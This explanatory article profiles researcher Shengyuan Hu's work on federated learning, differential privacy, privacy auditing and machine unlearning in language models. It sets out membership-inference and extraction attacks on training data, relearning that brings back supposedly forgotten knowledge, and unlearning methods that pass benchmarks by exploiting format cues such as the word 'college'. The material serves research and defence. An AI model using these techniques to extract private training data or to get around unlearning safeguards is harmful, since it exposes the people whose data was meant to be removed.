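# Shengyuan Hu: from federated learning to the limits of unlearning in language models

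## Who is Shengyuan Hu, and what does Hu work on now?

Shengyuan Hu is a machine-learning researcher who studies what outsiders can learn from a model about its training data. Hu completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and is now a research scientist at Meta. Hu's earlier papers are mostly about how phones or hospitals can train a model together without handing over their records. Later papers examine whether a developer can make a language model forget something it has learned. This matters because deleting a person's file achieves little if a model trained on the file can still reproduce it.

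### From Cornell to Meta

Hu worked as a teaching assistant at Cornell University from 2017 to 2019, in discrete mathematics, algorithms and then machine learning. Hu's personal home page lists these posts with no Cornell degree beside them. Hu interned in software engineering at the online-course company MasterClass in 2018 and in research engineering at Uber in 2019. An early paper, with Tao Yu, Chuan Guo, Wei-Lun Chao and Kilian Weinberger, proposed a defense against adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Hu also co-authored a biology paper about soil microbes and seed yield.

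Hu did a doctorate in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and interned twice at Meta during it, remotely in 2021 and at FAIR, the company's AI research laboratory, in 2023. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) lists Hu's dissertation, *Advancing Privacy for Large Scale Machine Learning Systems and Models*, under 2025.

On the home page, Hu describes the Meta job as mainly studying memorization in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generating synthetic data. The page is undated, and its newest papers are from 2025, but *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, June 2026) still lists Meta as Hu's affiliation. Two of Hu's coauthors on that paper, Matthew Grange and Luca Melis, had worked with Hu at Meta the year before, so this is the same person.

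Virginia Smith, Hu's doctoral adviser, is a co-author on ten of the thirteen papers on Hu's home page. Smith came to Carnegie Mellon from Berkeley and Stanford and works on privacy, fairness and robustness in distributed learning, according to MIT Technology Review's *Virginia Smith*. Zhiwei Steven Wu is a co-author on seven, though Hu names only Smith as adviser. Tian Li, another doctoral student working with Smith according to UT Austin's *Tian Li*, was first author of Ditto, one of Hu's earliest papers, which presents a federated learning method. Pratiksha Thaker and Yiwei Fu joined Hu's later work on unlearning and privacy audits.

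### Five ideas the papers rely on

**Federated learning** trains a model across many devices or institutions that keep their raw data and share only model updates. A familiar example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Each phone (a "client") downloads the current model, adjusts it to what its owner types and sends back the adjustment. A server averages the adjustments from many phones and starts another round. Google researchers introduced the method in 2017 for the company's mobile devices, according to Innovators Under 35's *Virginia Smith*. The messages stay on the phone, but the updates depend on them, so someone who inspects the updates or the finished model may still learn something about the messages.

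**Differential privacy** puts a limit on that. It is a guarantee that the output of a computation changes little, in probability, when one person's data is added or removed. Suppose a clinic publishes its exact number of diabetic patients every day. If one patient registers on Tuesday and the count goes up by one, anybody who knows about the registration knows the diagnosis. Random noise in the published count hides the change. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

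$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon bounds the change, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Leaving delta aside, an epsilon of 0.1 lets one record make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. An epsilon of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an epsilon of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. Delta is a small allowance for cases that break the bound. In machine learning, $M$ is the whole training run and the output is the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far any single example can move the model at each step and then adds noise.

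**Memorization** is a model's retention of specific training examples, which an outsider can extract or detect. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) invented patients, gave each one a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib", and mixed these planted records, known as canaries, into 5,000 other artificial medical records. No model could work out the drug name from general medical knowledge, so a model that assigns the name a high probability when asked about the patient must have memorized the record.

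Zhao and colleagues introduced the records through **fine-tuning**, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For example, a hospital might train a general language model on its own discharge notes so that the model learns the hospital's style and vocabulary, but the model may also learn information about the patients.

**Machine unlearning** means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. If one of the hospital's patients withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the patient's file, but the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Retraining from scratch without the file would remove its influence, but few developers of large models will do this for each request because it takes so much computation. Most proposals therefore use approximate unlearning, which updates the existing model with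 much less computation but usually doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

The inequality above connects the two halves of Hu's career. Let $D'$ be the dataset without the patient. Differential privacy guarantees in advance that the model will be close to one trained on $D'$. Unlearning is an attempt to produce such a model afterwards, starting from one trained without that guarantee.

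### Measuring leakage with PrivacyGuard

A formal epsilon covers the worst case, which can be far from what an actual attacker achieves. Zhao and colleagues trained with an epsilon of 8, which in theory permits that factor of 3,000, but the invented drug names remained hard to recover even when a record appeared 64 times. The protected model was also clearly worse at predicting medical records than most of the alternatives. Melis and six colleagues, including Hu, argue that formal bounds are often too conservative and reduce performance too much, and that developers should also attack their own models and measure what leaks. PrivacyGuard is Meta's open-source software for doing so. It separates the attacks from the analysis of their results, so an auditor can run a computationally intensive attack once and then examine the scores in several ways.

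Its central attack is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training set. The paper demonstrates one version, the likelihood ratio attack, at greatest length. The attacker trains a set of comparison models, known as shadow models, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them. The attacker then measures each model's confidence in the record's correct label. This gives two bell curves, one for models that were trained on the record and one for models that were not. The attacker scores how much better the target model's confidence fits the first curve than the second, and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold.

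Getting from guesses to epsilon takes one step. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker would say "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting both into the definition gives $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, and therefore

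$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}\right).$$

Suppose an attacker correctly flags 10 in every 1,000 members and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 non-members. If delta is negligible, epsilon is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If the developer had promised an epsilon of 1, either the code would have a bug or the claim would be false. The same calculation works for correct and mistaken guesses of "non-member", and PrivacyGuard takes the larger of the two results.

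Melis and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one target model and seven comparison models, each on about 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. The "online" attack uses both comparison models that were trained on the image and ones that were not. The "offline" attack takes less computation because it uses only the second group.

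| Attack on the same target model | AUC | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 0.6074 | 2.37 |
| Offline | 0.5297 | 1.11 |

AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even the online attack is weak by that measure. The epsilon column covers only the images the attacker is surest about, with the threshold set to catch 1% of members. At that threshold, an epsilon of 2.37 corresponds to nearly eleven correct accusations for each false one, which an average over all images would have hidden.

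### What the number cannot prove

Both rows of the table use the same target model, and changing only the attack more than doubled the measured epsilon. A measured epsilon is a lower bound on how much a model leaks. It can refute a privacy claim, but it cannot show that a model is safe, because a better attack may raise it.

Hu has also worked on better attacks of this kind. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni et al., 2025), which Hu co-wrote with Thaker, Wu and others, examines audits that plant many canaries in a single training run, so the auditor doesn't have to train the model repeatedly. The researchers found that stronger membership inference improves audits of DP-SGD. They also compared two ways of turning guesses into an epsilon, and neither consistently beat the other.

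The 2.37 for CIFAR-10 is better read as a generous estimate of what the attack found than as a proven minimum. Melis and colleagues resample the attack scores a thousand times, compute a 95% interval, and define the empirical epsilon as its upper end. An auditor who wants a floor that the true epsilon very probably exceeds would quote the lower end, which can be much smaller. For another attack in the same paper, which used three comparison models, the interval runs from −0.75 to 1.76. The upper end would suggest moderate leakage even though the lower end, being below zero, doesn't establish that there was any.

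Resampling also assumes that the canaries give independent results, which they don't when one model trains on all of them together. PrivacyGuard includes a method for that case, developed by Saeed Mahloujifar, Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri. Mahloujifar and Chaudhuri had earlier written a paper with Hu, Smith and Guo on getting more privacy from the same amount of noise.

The choice of canaries matters at least as much as the statistics. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes in some of them. Codes that appeared only twice left a clear trace in a run that mixed canaries of many frequencies, but no trace when every canary appeared twice. This may be partly because the mixed run contained more canary appearances in total. An auditor who saw only one run would have drawn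 the wrong conclusion about the other. The wording of the canary had an even stronger effect. If the input email already contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could hardly recall it later. If the model had to produce the code without seeing it in the input, it memorized the code after few repetitions. A company that gets a low score with the first kind of canary therefore learns little about customer records that resemble the second.

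### Memorization in language models

For language models PrivacyGuard adds a more direct test. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it continues with the original text. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a single try says little. Melis and colleagues instead calculate the probability $p_z$ that one try reproduces the passage $z$ exactly, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is then

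$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each try, it has an even chance of producing it within 69 tries. A user could make that many by hand in an afternoon, and a script could make them much faster. Melis and colleagues applied the test to Pythia-12B, an open language model, using 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the model 50 tokens from each email and checked whether it produced the next 50. Under random sampling, a single try produced the original passage for 2% of the emails, but 6.8% had more than a 1% chance per try, and a single-try test would have missed most of these.

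Synthetic data, Hu's other subject at Meta, is a possible remedy because a model can train on artificial records instead of real ones. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins and OpenAI, had a language model rewrite each medical record before fine-tuning. Telling the model to replace rare details with plausible fictions balanced privacy and performance better than having it simply paraphrase. Removing names and addresses did little, because it left in rare details such as an unusual drug. However, the rewriting carries no formal guarantee, and the evidence for it is again that particular attacks failed.

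Computer code makes the problem harder, since every word in a program can change without changing what the program does. The June 2026 paper by Meeus and colleagues studies this. They gave models the openings of functions from the models' training data, then had an AI coding agent run the original and the model's version of each function on ten inputs. They counted a function as "functionally memorized" if at least 80% of the results matched, the text did not closely match, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, failed the same test. Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions qualified. In one case, the model reproduced a table of values for particular cities inside an entirely restructured program.

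Those rates are low, but Meeus and colleagues had selected functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, and for the largest model a text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behavioral test flagged. They acknowledge that the earlier version of a model is an imperfect control because it was trained on less data of every kind, so some of the matches may reflect the later version's better programming rather than memory of the function. They also tried to train the memorized functions out of a model, but every method they tested reduced its coding ability. They recommend that future work test whether such repairs withstand relearning, the return of supposedly unlearned knowledge after further fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues had demonstrated in 2025.

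## What did the federated learning and privacy papers contribute?

Hu's first papers at Carnegie Mellon address a weakness of ordinary federated learning. The server averages everyone's updates, so every client gets the same model. If most people type only in English, someone who mixes Polish and English gets a keyboard that suits the majority. Averaging also makes the model vulnerable to attack, because a malicious client can send a false update with numbers large enough to dominate the average.

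The obvious remedies for these two problems conflict. To help the clients that the shared model serves badly, a server can give more weight to those with a high loss, a measure of the model's error. But attackers with deliberately wrong data also have high losses, so they gain influence. To keep attackers out, the server can discard unusual updates, but honest clients with rare data send unusual updates too. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020; published at ICML 2021) tried to solve both problems with personalization, which gives each client its own model, adapted to that client's data, while still learning from the others.

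### Ditto

Ditto adds one step to each round of ordinary federated learning. Besides training its copy of the shared model, each client trains a second, personal model, which never leaves the device. In this step, client $k$ looks for the personal model $v$ that minimizes

$$F_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v - w \rVert^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data and $w$ is the shared model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the shared model, and lambda sets its strength. At zero, the client learns only from its own data. As lambda grows, the personal model approaches the shared one.

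Suppose the model is a single number. The client's loss is $(v-4)^2/2$, so its own data point to 4, and the shared value is 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(v-4) + \lambda(v-1) = 0$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{4+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The personal value is 3 when lambda is 0.5 and 2 when lambda is 2.

This helps with fairness, which Li and colleagues define as even performance across clients. This unusual client's loss falls from 4.5 at the shared value of 1 to 0.5 at its personal value of 3. A typical client, whose own best value is already 1, gains nothing, so the gap between them narrows. It also helps with robustness. If attackers drag the shared value from 1 to 10, the personal value moves from 3 to 6 when lambda is 0.5, and from 2 to 8 when lambda is 2.

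A small lambda looks better on both counts, but the client's 4 may be an accident of having little data. Li and colleagues worked out the best setting for a simple case in which each client estimates one number from $n$ noisy measurements. Without attackers it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the client's own average due to chance, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values among clients. If the first variance is half the second, the best lambda is 0.5 and the client in the example should choose 3. More attackers, or stronger ones, lower the best lambda. In this simple case, the same lambda gives both the smallest average error and the most even results.

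The experiments used real learning tasks, including FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes in which each client holds its own characters. The table shows the average FEMNIST accuracy on honest clients, in percent, with the standard deviation among them in brackets. TERM is an earlier method designed for fairness.

| Method | No attack | 80% of clients have random labels | 20% of clients send scaled-up false updates |
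|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 80.4 (11) | 57.4 (15) | 31.4 (13) |
| Each client alone | 62.8 (15) | 60.7 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
| TERM | 80.9 (11) | 47.8 (12) | 29.9 (11) |
| Ditto | 83.4 (9) | 67.2 (13) | 61.3 (13) |

TERM did worst under both attacks, as expected from the conflict between fairness and robustness. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest method designed to resist attacks. On clean data, Ditto was 5 points more accurate than TERM, with about 10% less variance among clients.

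Ditto doesn't always perform best. In the last column, clients that ignored the shared model did slightly better, probably because even a small lambda lets in some of the corruption. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, another personalization method reached 75.6% with half the clients poisoned, against 72.1% for Ditto. Clients in the experiments also chose from smaller values of lambda when an attack was strong, which assumes that each client can tell when it is, and a real phone may not be able to.

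### Keeping one client's data from the others

Ditto added no noise, so the shared model could still reveal something about its training data. *Private Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2021) added differential privacy to a very similar method. Multi-task learning means training several related models together, here one for each client.

The usual definition doesn't suit personalization. If it has to protect a client's entire dataset, then no output may depend much on that dataset, and the outputs include the client's own model. Hu and colleagues tried this on FEMNIST, and the resulting models were barely better than random guessing. They therefore used a weaker guarantee, joint differential privacy, which leaves the client's own model out of the comparison:

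$$\Pr[M(D)_{-k} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')_{-k} \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ differ in all of client $k$'s data, and $M(D)_{-k}$ is the set of every model except client $k$'s. Even if all the other clients pool their data and models, they can learn little about client $k$.

The noise enters at the server. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size $\gamma$, averages the updates, adds random noise and sends out the result. Each client then trains its personal model without further noise. When all $m$ clients take part in all $T$ rounds, the noise needs a standard deviation of

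$$\sigma = \frac{4\gamma\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon m}.$$

Doubling the number of clients halves the noise, which makes the method better suited to a million phones than to ten hospitals.

On all three datasets, the private personalized models were more accurate than a private shared model with the same epsilon. The advantage was less consistent when every client fine-tuned its model afterwards. On FEMNIST, after simple fine-tuning, the personalized models reached 67.7% accuracy and the shared model 65.3% at an epsilon of 2, but at an epsilon of 0.8 the personalized models reached 64.0% and the shared model 64.8%. Without privacy, the personalized models reached 83.2%, about 15 points more than at an epsilon of 2, the looser of the two privacy guarantees.

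The guarantee requires clients to trust the server, because the server sees each update before adding noise. It also offers no protection against someone who obtains a client's own model, because the definition excludes that model.

### Protecting the patients inside a hospital

*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) protects individual records rather than whole clients. When the clients are hospitals, the people who need privacy are the patients, and a hospital's participation may be public knowledge. Each institution therefore sets its own epsilon for its records, runs DP-SGD on its own computers, and sends out only updates that already contain noise. The patients' protection then doesn't depend on trusting the server, and joining the federation uses no more of the privacy budget than training alone.

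This creates a trade-off. Each hospital adds its noise independently, so much of it cancels out in an average, which is a reason to share. But hospitals have different patients, and an average may suit none of them, which is a reason to train alone. Liu and colleagues balanced the two with mean-regularized multi-task learning, in which each hospital trains a personal model with a penalty for its distance from the average of all the personal models. Lambda again sets the strength of the penalty. For the estimation of a single number, the best value is

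$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n + \sigma_{\mathrm{DP}}^2/n^2}{\tau^2}.$$

This is the earlier formula for Ditto with the privacy noise added to the numerator. Unlike attackers, privacy noise is a reason to rely more on the others rather than less.

The paper's error formulas show how much this can matter. Take ten hospitals whose true values have a variance of 1. Chance gives each hospital's own estimate an error variance of 1, and privacy noise adds 3 more. The expected squared errors are then:

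| Method | Without privacy noise | With privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| One shared average | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Best mixture | 0.55 (lambda = 1) | 1.12 (lambda = 4) |

A hospital has no reason to prefer the average to its own estimate without privacy, but with privacy its own estimate is about three times worse. The mixture is still best, though its advantage over the plain average is smaller and would nearly vanish with stronger privacy.

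Experiments on four datasets, including school exam results and road-sensor readings, broadly followed this pattern. The method matched or beat the alternatives except under very strict privacy, where plain averaging could do better. Ditto did worse because it trains two models on the same records. Each pass over the records uses up some privacy, so a fixed epsilon requires more noise. Fine-tuning a shared model also did poorly, since each hospital's noise comes back as soon as it trains alone.

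The main difficulty is choosing lambda. Each value that a hospital tries on its records uses up some privacy, and the comparisons don't count this loss. When Liu and colleagues counted it in their simplified model, trying an average of ten values could cancel the advantage over working alone or using the plain average. A hospital might then do better by not tuning lambda. The analysis also assumes that each person has only one record in the whole federation, which is often untrue of patients who change hospitals.

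### The pandemic-forecasting prize

The paper soon had a practical trial in a competition for privacy-preserving federated learning held by the US and UK governments. The White House (2023) announced the winners that March. A Carnegie Mellon team called "puffle" came first among the US entries in pandemic forecasting and won $100,000. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the team's members as Ken Ziyu Liu, Hu, Tian Li, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith on its official page, *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*. It isn't clear from the published accounts which parts of the entry were Hu's.

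The organizers supplied an artificial population modeled on Virginia, with about 7.7 million people and 186 million contacts. Teams received 56 days of infection data, divided among regions, and had to predict who would catch the disease in the following week. Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, explain how the NeurIPS paper led to their solution. In that solution, they described each person by age, activities, recent infections and a sample of contacts. Each region then trained a simple linear classifier, with a penalty for moving away from the average of the regions' classifiers.

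The win is weak evidence that strong privacy works in practice. Liu and Smith report that the team chose an epsilon above 500, which lets one person's data make an outcome more than $10^{217}$ times as likely. The team intended the noise as a practical defense against attacks rather than a formal guarantee. The pandemic track had only four complete submissions, according to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. The judges also scored efficiency, adaptability and ease of use, all of which favor a simple method.

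ETH Zurich's team, which won the prize for attacking the entries, was harsher. In its summary on the NIST page, it reported that the pandemic solutions had little utility and did no better than models that each region could train alone with more privacy, but it gave no figures for individual teams. Under the 2022 formula, this could happen because the numerator is small with so little noise and so many people in each region, which leaves little for averaging to improve.

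### A limit on each group's loss

Even performance across clients doesn't guarantee even performance across groups of people. A model could work equally well in every hospital and still be worse for women than for men in all of them. Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, put a ceiling $\zeta$ on the average loss of each group $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y) \mid A = a] \le \zeta.$$

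Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model $h$ on a person with data $x$ and correct answer $y$. Many earlier methods tried to make the groups' losses equal. If one group has a loss of 0.2 and another has 0.4, a model can make them equal by getting worse for the first group. A ceiling of 0.3 requires the model to improve for the second group but doesn't require any change for the first. If the loss function is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which training could get stuck, the problem with a ceiling is convex too. Requiring equal losses generally destroys that property.

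The server enforces the ceiling by keeping a weight for each group. Clients train the shared model and report their losses by group, and the server raises the weights of groups whose losses exceed the ceiling so that those losses count more in the next rounds. If no model can meet the ceiling, as when $\zeta$ is zero and the data contain unavoidable errors, the procedure may return no model.

Hu and colleagues tested this on predictions of criminal reoffending, on employment data from the 50 US states and on CelebA. In every case they found settings that lowered both the worst group's loss and the overall error compared with ordinary federated averaging. But lowering the worst group's loss further eventually raised the overall error. Applying the ceiling across all clients together worked better than applying it within each client separately.

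The paper proves bounds on how closely the trained model keeps to the ceiling, including on new data, but the proofs require convex losses, so they don't cover the neural networks also used in the experiments. The guarantee is weakest for small groups because the margin for error on new data is inversely proportional to group size. The margin for a group of 100 people is about 100 times wider than for a group of 10,000. Clients also have to report group losses along with model updates, and Hu and colleagues leave the privacy risk of that extra information to future work.

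### Less leakage from the same noise

Noise reduces accuracy, so it is useful to have a better way of calculating how much protection it gives. *Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support* (Hu, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2024), which Hu worked on at Meta, starts from the fact that ordinary differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. Per-instance differential privacy fixes the actual dataset and bounds the effect of adding any one record to it. For a simple average with standard bell-curve noise, both give the same guarantee, because the noise hides a change of a given size equally well whatever the average's value.

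Restricting the output to a fixed range changes this. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the computer replaces results above 1 with 1 and results below −1 with −1. In a dataset where one person's record moves the true value from 5 to 6, the output is 1 over 99.99% of the time with or without the record, so an observer learns almost nothing. In a dataset where the record moves the value from 0 to 1, the restriction helps much less. Ordinary differential privacy must allow for the second dataset, but a per-instance bound for the first can include the extra protection. The paper proves that the restriction never weakens the per-instance bound. It also analyzes a variant that draws the noisy result only from within the range.

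Restricting the range discards information about the size of each adjustment, but training often works with little more than the direction. On CIFAR-10, the restriction reduced the per-instance epsilon by about 32% at 98% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, one model kept 80% accuracy with a reduction of about 12%. For an epsilon of 1, a 30% reduction would lower the permitted factor from 2.7 to 2.0.

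These gains are useful, but the setting was narrow. The experiments on per-instance epsilon trained only a final linear layer on existing image models and used the whole dataset at every step. Large-scale training uses small random batches, for which the researchers had no efficient way to calculate the bound. A per-instance epsilon also depends on the private data, so publishing it can leak information, and the researchers advise against publishing it unconditionally.

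### Communication, incentives and larger models

Hu also worked on practical problems in federated learning. In *FedSynth* (Hu, Goetz and colleagues, 2022), clients send small artificial datasets instead of full model updates. This method beat a standard compression method on three benchmarks at light compression, but lost to it on two of them at heavier compression. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Ngo, Hu, Zheng, Smith and Wu, 2023) treats federated learning as a game in which the value of taking part depends on who else does.

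Much of the current interest is in larger models. *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (2024), which studies how much effort clients put into training, cites two 2025 papers on open problems, one about federated foundation models and the other about federated language models built for reasoning. It also lists the balance between privacy and accuracy as future work. Hu's federated experiments mostly trained linear classifiers and small neural networks, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the same methods would perform on a model with several billion weights.

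## How did Hu's research turn to language models and unlearning?

Nearly all the papers Hu wrote as a doctoral student up to 2023 are about federated learning. In 2024 Hu co-wrote four papers on large language models (LLMs), which the home page lists under "Safety in LLM". The first, in February, was about watermarks. A paper on guardrails followed in March, the relearning study in June and a critique of unlearning benchmarks in October. Smith co-wrote all four and Wu three. Hu also continued the earlier line of work that year with the paper on noise with a restricted range. On the home page, Hu gives no reason for the change.

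The best evidence of how Hu connects federated learning and unlearning is the title of Hu's 2025 Carnegie Mellon dissertation, *Advancing Privacy for Large Scale Machine Learning Systems and Models*, where privacy is the common theme. "Systems" could cover networks of phones or hospitals, and "models" could cover language models, though the title doesn't mention federated learning or unlearning.

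The watermarking paper has the least to do with privacy. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets a developer check whether the model wrote a text. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that properties that make a watermark useful can also make it vulnerable. For example, a tool that detects watermarks would help the public, but it would also help people who want to defeat them.

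### Can a filter do the work of unlearning?

Most researchers who try to make a language model forget something fine-tune it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, including Hu, tested how well guardrails could work instead. A guardrail is a prompt or filter that changes what users see without changing the model's weights. For example, a hospital might block any answer that contains a former patient's name. The researchers assumed that users can reach the model only through the developer's server, and that they ask ordinary questions without trying to trick it.

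Thaker and colleagues began with "Who's Harry Potter?", a 2023 benchmark by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich for making a model forget the novels. GPT-4 rates a model's answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Thaker and colleagues instead put an instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series. This halved the small model's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The instruction worked better on larger models, and GPT-4 got the lowest score of all, though it was grading its own answers.

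The instruction also lowered the small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among the four options. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7%.

A second benchmark, TOFU, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Here the instruction didn't change the answers at all, so Thaker and colleagues tried filtering the answers. They asked a language model whether each answer contained information about a forgotten author, trained a small classifier to make the same decision, or simply searched the answer for the authors' names. These are the results for 20 authors, in percent:

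| Filter | Questions about forgotten authors refused | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 92 | 100 |

Llama-2-7B blocked most answers whether or not they concerned a forgotten author. The name search did well because nearly every TOFU question or answer contains one author's full name. When the researchers later searched the questions too, they caught 99.7%. Real information rarely includes names so consistently. A sentence about "the mayor's youngest daughter" can identify someone without a name, and a name search would miss it.

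The third benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Filtering the answers doesn't work when each one is a single letter, so the researchers filtered the questions. They had Llama-2-7B judge whether a question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. A preliminary check let through questions on unrelated subjects.

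The next table compares this filter and a one-sentence prompt with SSD and RMU, two unlearning methods that change the weights. It gives accuracy in percent. On the dangerous questions, lower is better, and guessing would score about 25.

| Method | Dangerous biology | Dangerous chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
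| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Question filter | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter suppressed about as much as SSD and did far less damage to general knowledge. RMU did much better than the filter on biology but did not change the chemistry score. Thaker and colleagues conclude that guardrails can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning, but the biology scores don't support that conclusion when the filter is compared with RMU.

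### Hiding knowledge or removing it

A guardrail leaves the data's influence in the weights, and many researchers argue that only a change to the weights counts as unlearning. Thaker and colleagues accept that guardrails don't meet the formal definitions. But they point out that other researchers had already gotten the fine-tuned model to produce Harry Potter material, and that nobody had shown fine-tuning to be more reliable than guardrails.

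They also ask who could access the hidden knowledge. If a developer has already published a model's weights, people may have copies from before the unlearning, and it is too late to withdraw the data. If the weights have stayed private, outsiders see only the model's answers, which a filter can change just as well as fine-tuning can.

This argument works for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. It doesn't cover a developer who unlearns the data before publishing the weights. In that case nobody outside has an earlier copy, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. A company that filters by searching for names must also keep a list of the people who asked it to forget them.

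The researchers also acknowledge that prompts may be easier to get around than changes to the weights, and that a filter can become slower and less accurate as the list of deletions grows. They suggest using guardrails as a temporary measure until the developer can fine-tune the model, and as a standard comparison for new unlearning methods. A guardrail tends to produce a plain refusal, whereas the fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer. In a hospital, a refusal would usually be safer, though it may reveal that something is being hidden.

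### Two questions at once

If a name search can almost solve TOFU, a high TOFU score is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extended this criticism to unlearning benchmarks in general. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 they reviewed, 82% tested models with separate questions for the forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, the data on which the model should keep performing well. Almost half used at least one of the same five benchmarks.

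Real questions can involve both the forget set and the retain set, so the researchers joined two TOFU questions. One asked for the name of an author in the forget set, born in Astana in 1952, and the other for the name of an author in the retain set, born in Accra in 1953. As it should, a model retrained without the forgotten authors couldn't name the Astana author but named the Accra author correctly.

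The unlearned models couldn't separate the two questions. A model trained to prefer refusals, through a method called preference optimization, declined to answer either one. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then scrambles them before they reach the model, failed to detect this pair and gave both names, though it more often refused both questions. Both methods had scored well on retain questions asked alone. Gradient ascent, an older method that reverses training on the forget set, answered retain questions nearly as well in pairs as alone, although it started from a lower score.

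The researchers made an even smaller change to the general-knowledge questions that accompany WMDP. They replaced one wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the data to be forgotten. This should make the questions easier, since the name of a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to an algebra problem, and the original model's accuracy did generally rise. But the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by about 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing. A version with extra training meant to make the unlearning more robust did worse than guessing in every category. Language models are often sensitive to wording, but the original model generally improved with the same change, which indicates that the unlearning itself had made the model fragile.

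A method can also succeed by exploiting the format of the test. The WMDP software puts a standard phrase before each question, naming its subject. The retain subjects generally included the word "college" and the forget subjects didn't, so ECO's classifier could sort them perfectly by that word. Without the phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than a coin toss. Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on half of the test questions. On the other half, it brought the model's accuracy on dangerous biology down to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU. But this result depended on training with questions in the same format as the test. When they instead trained the classifier on the scientific articles that WMDP provides for unlearning, it did no better than chance.

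These experiments show that an unlearning method can score well on a benchmark and still fail on ordinary questions, even without a clever attack. They covered only a handful of methods, so they don't show that every method fails in these ways.

### What the researchers recommended

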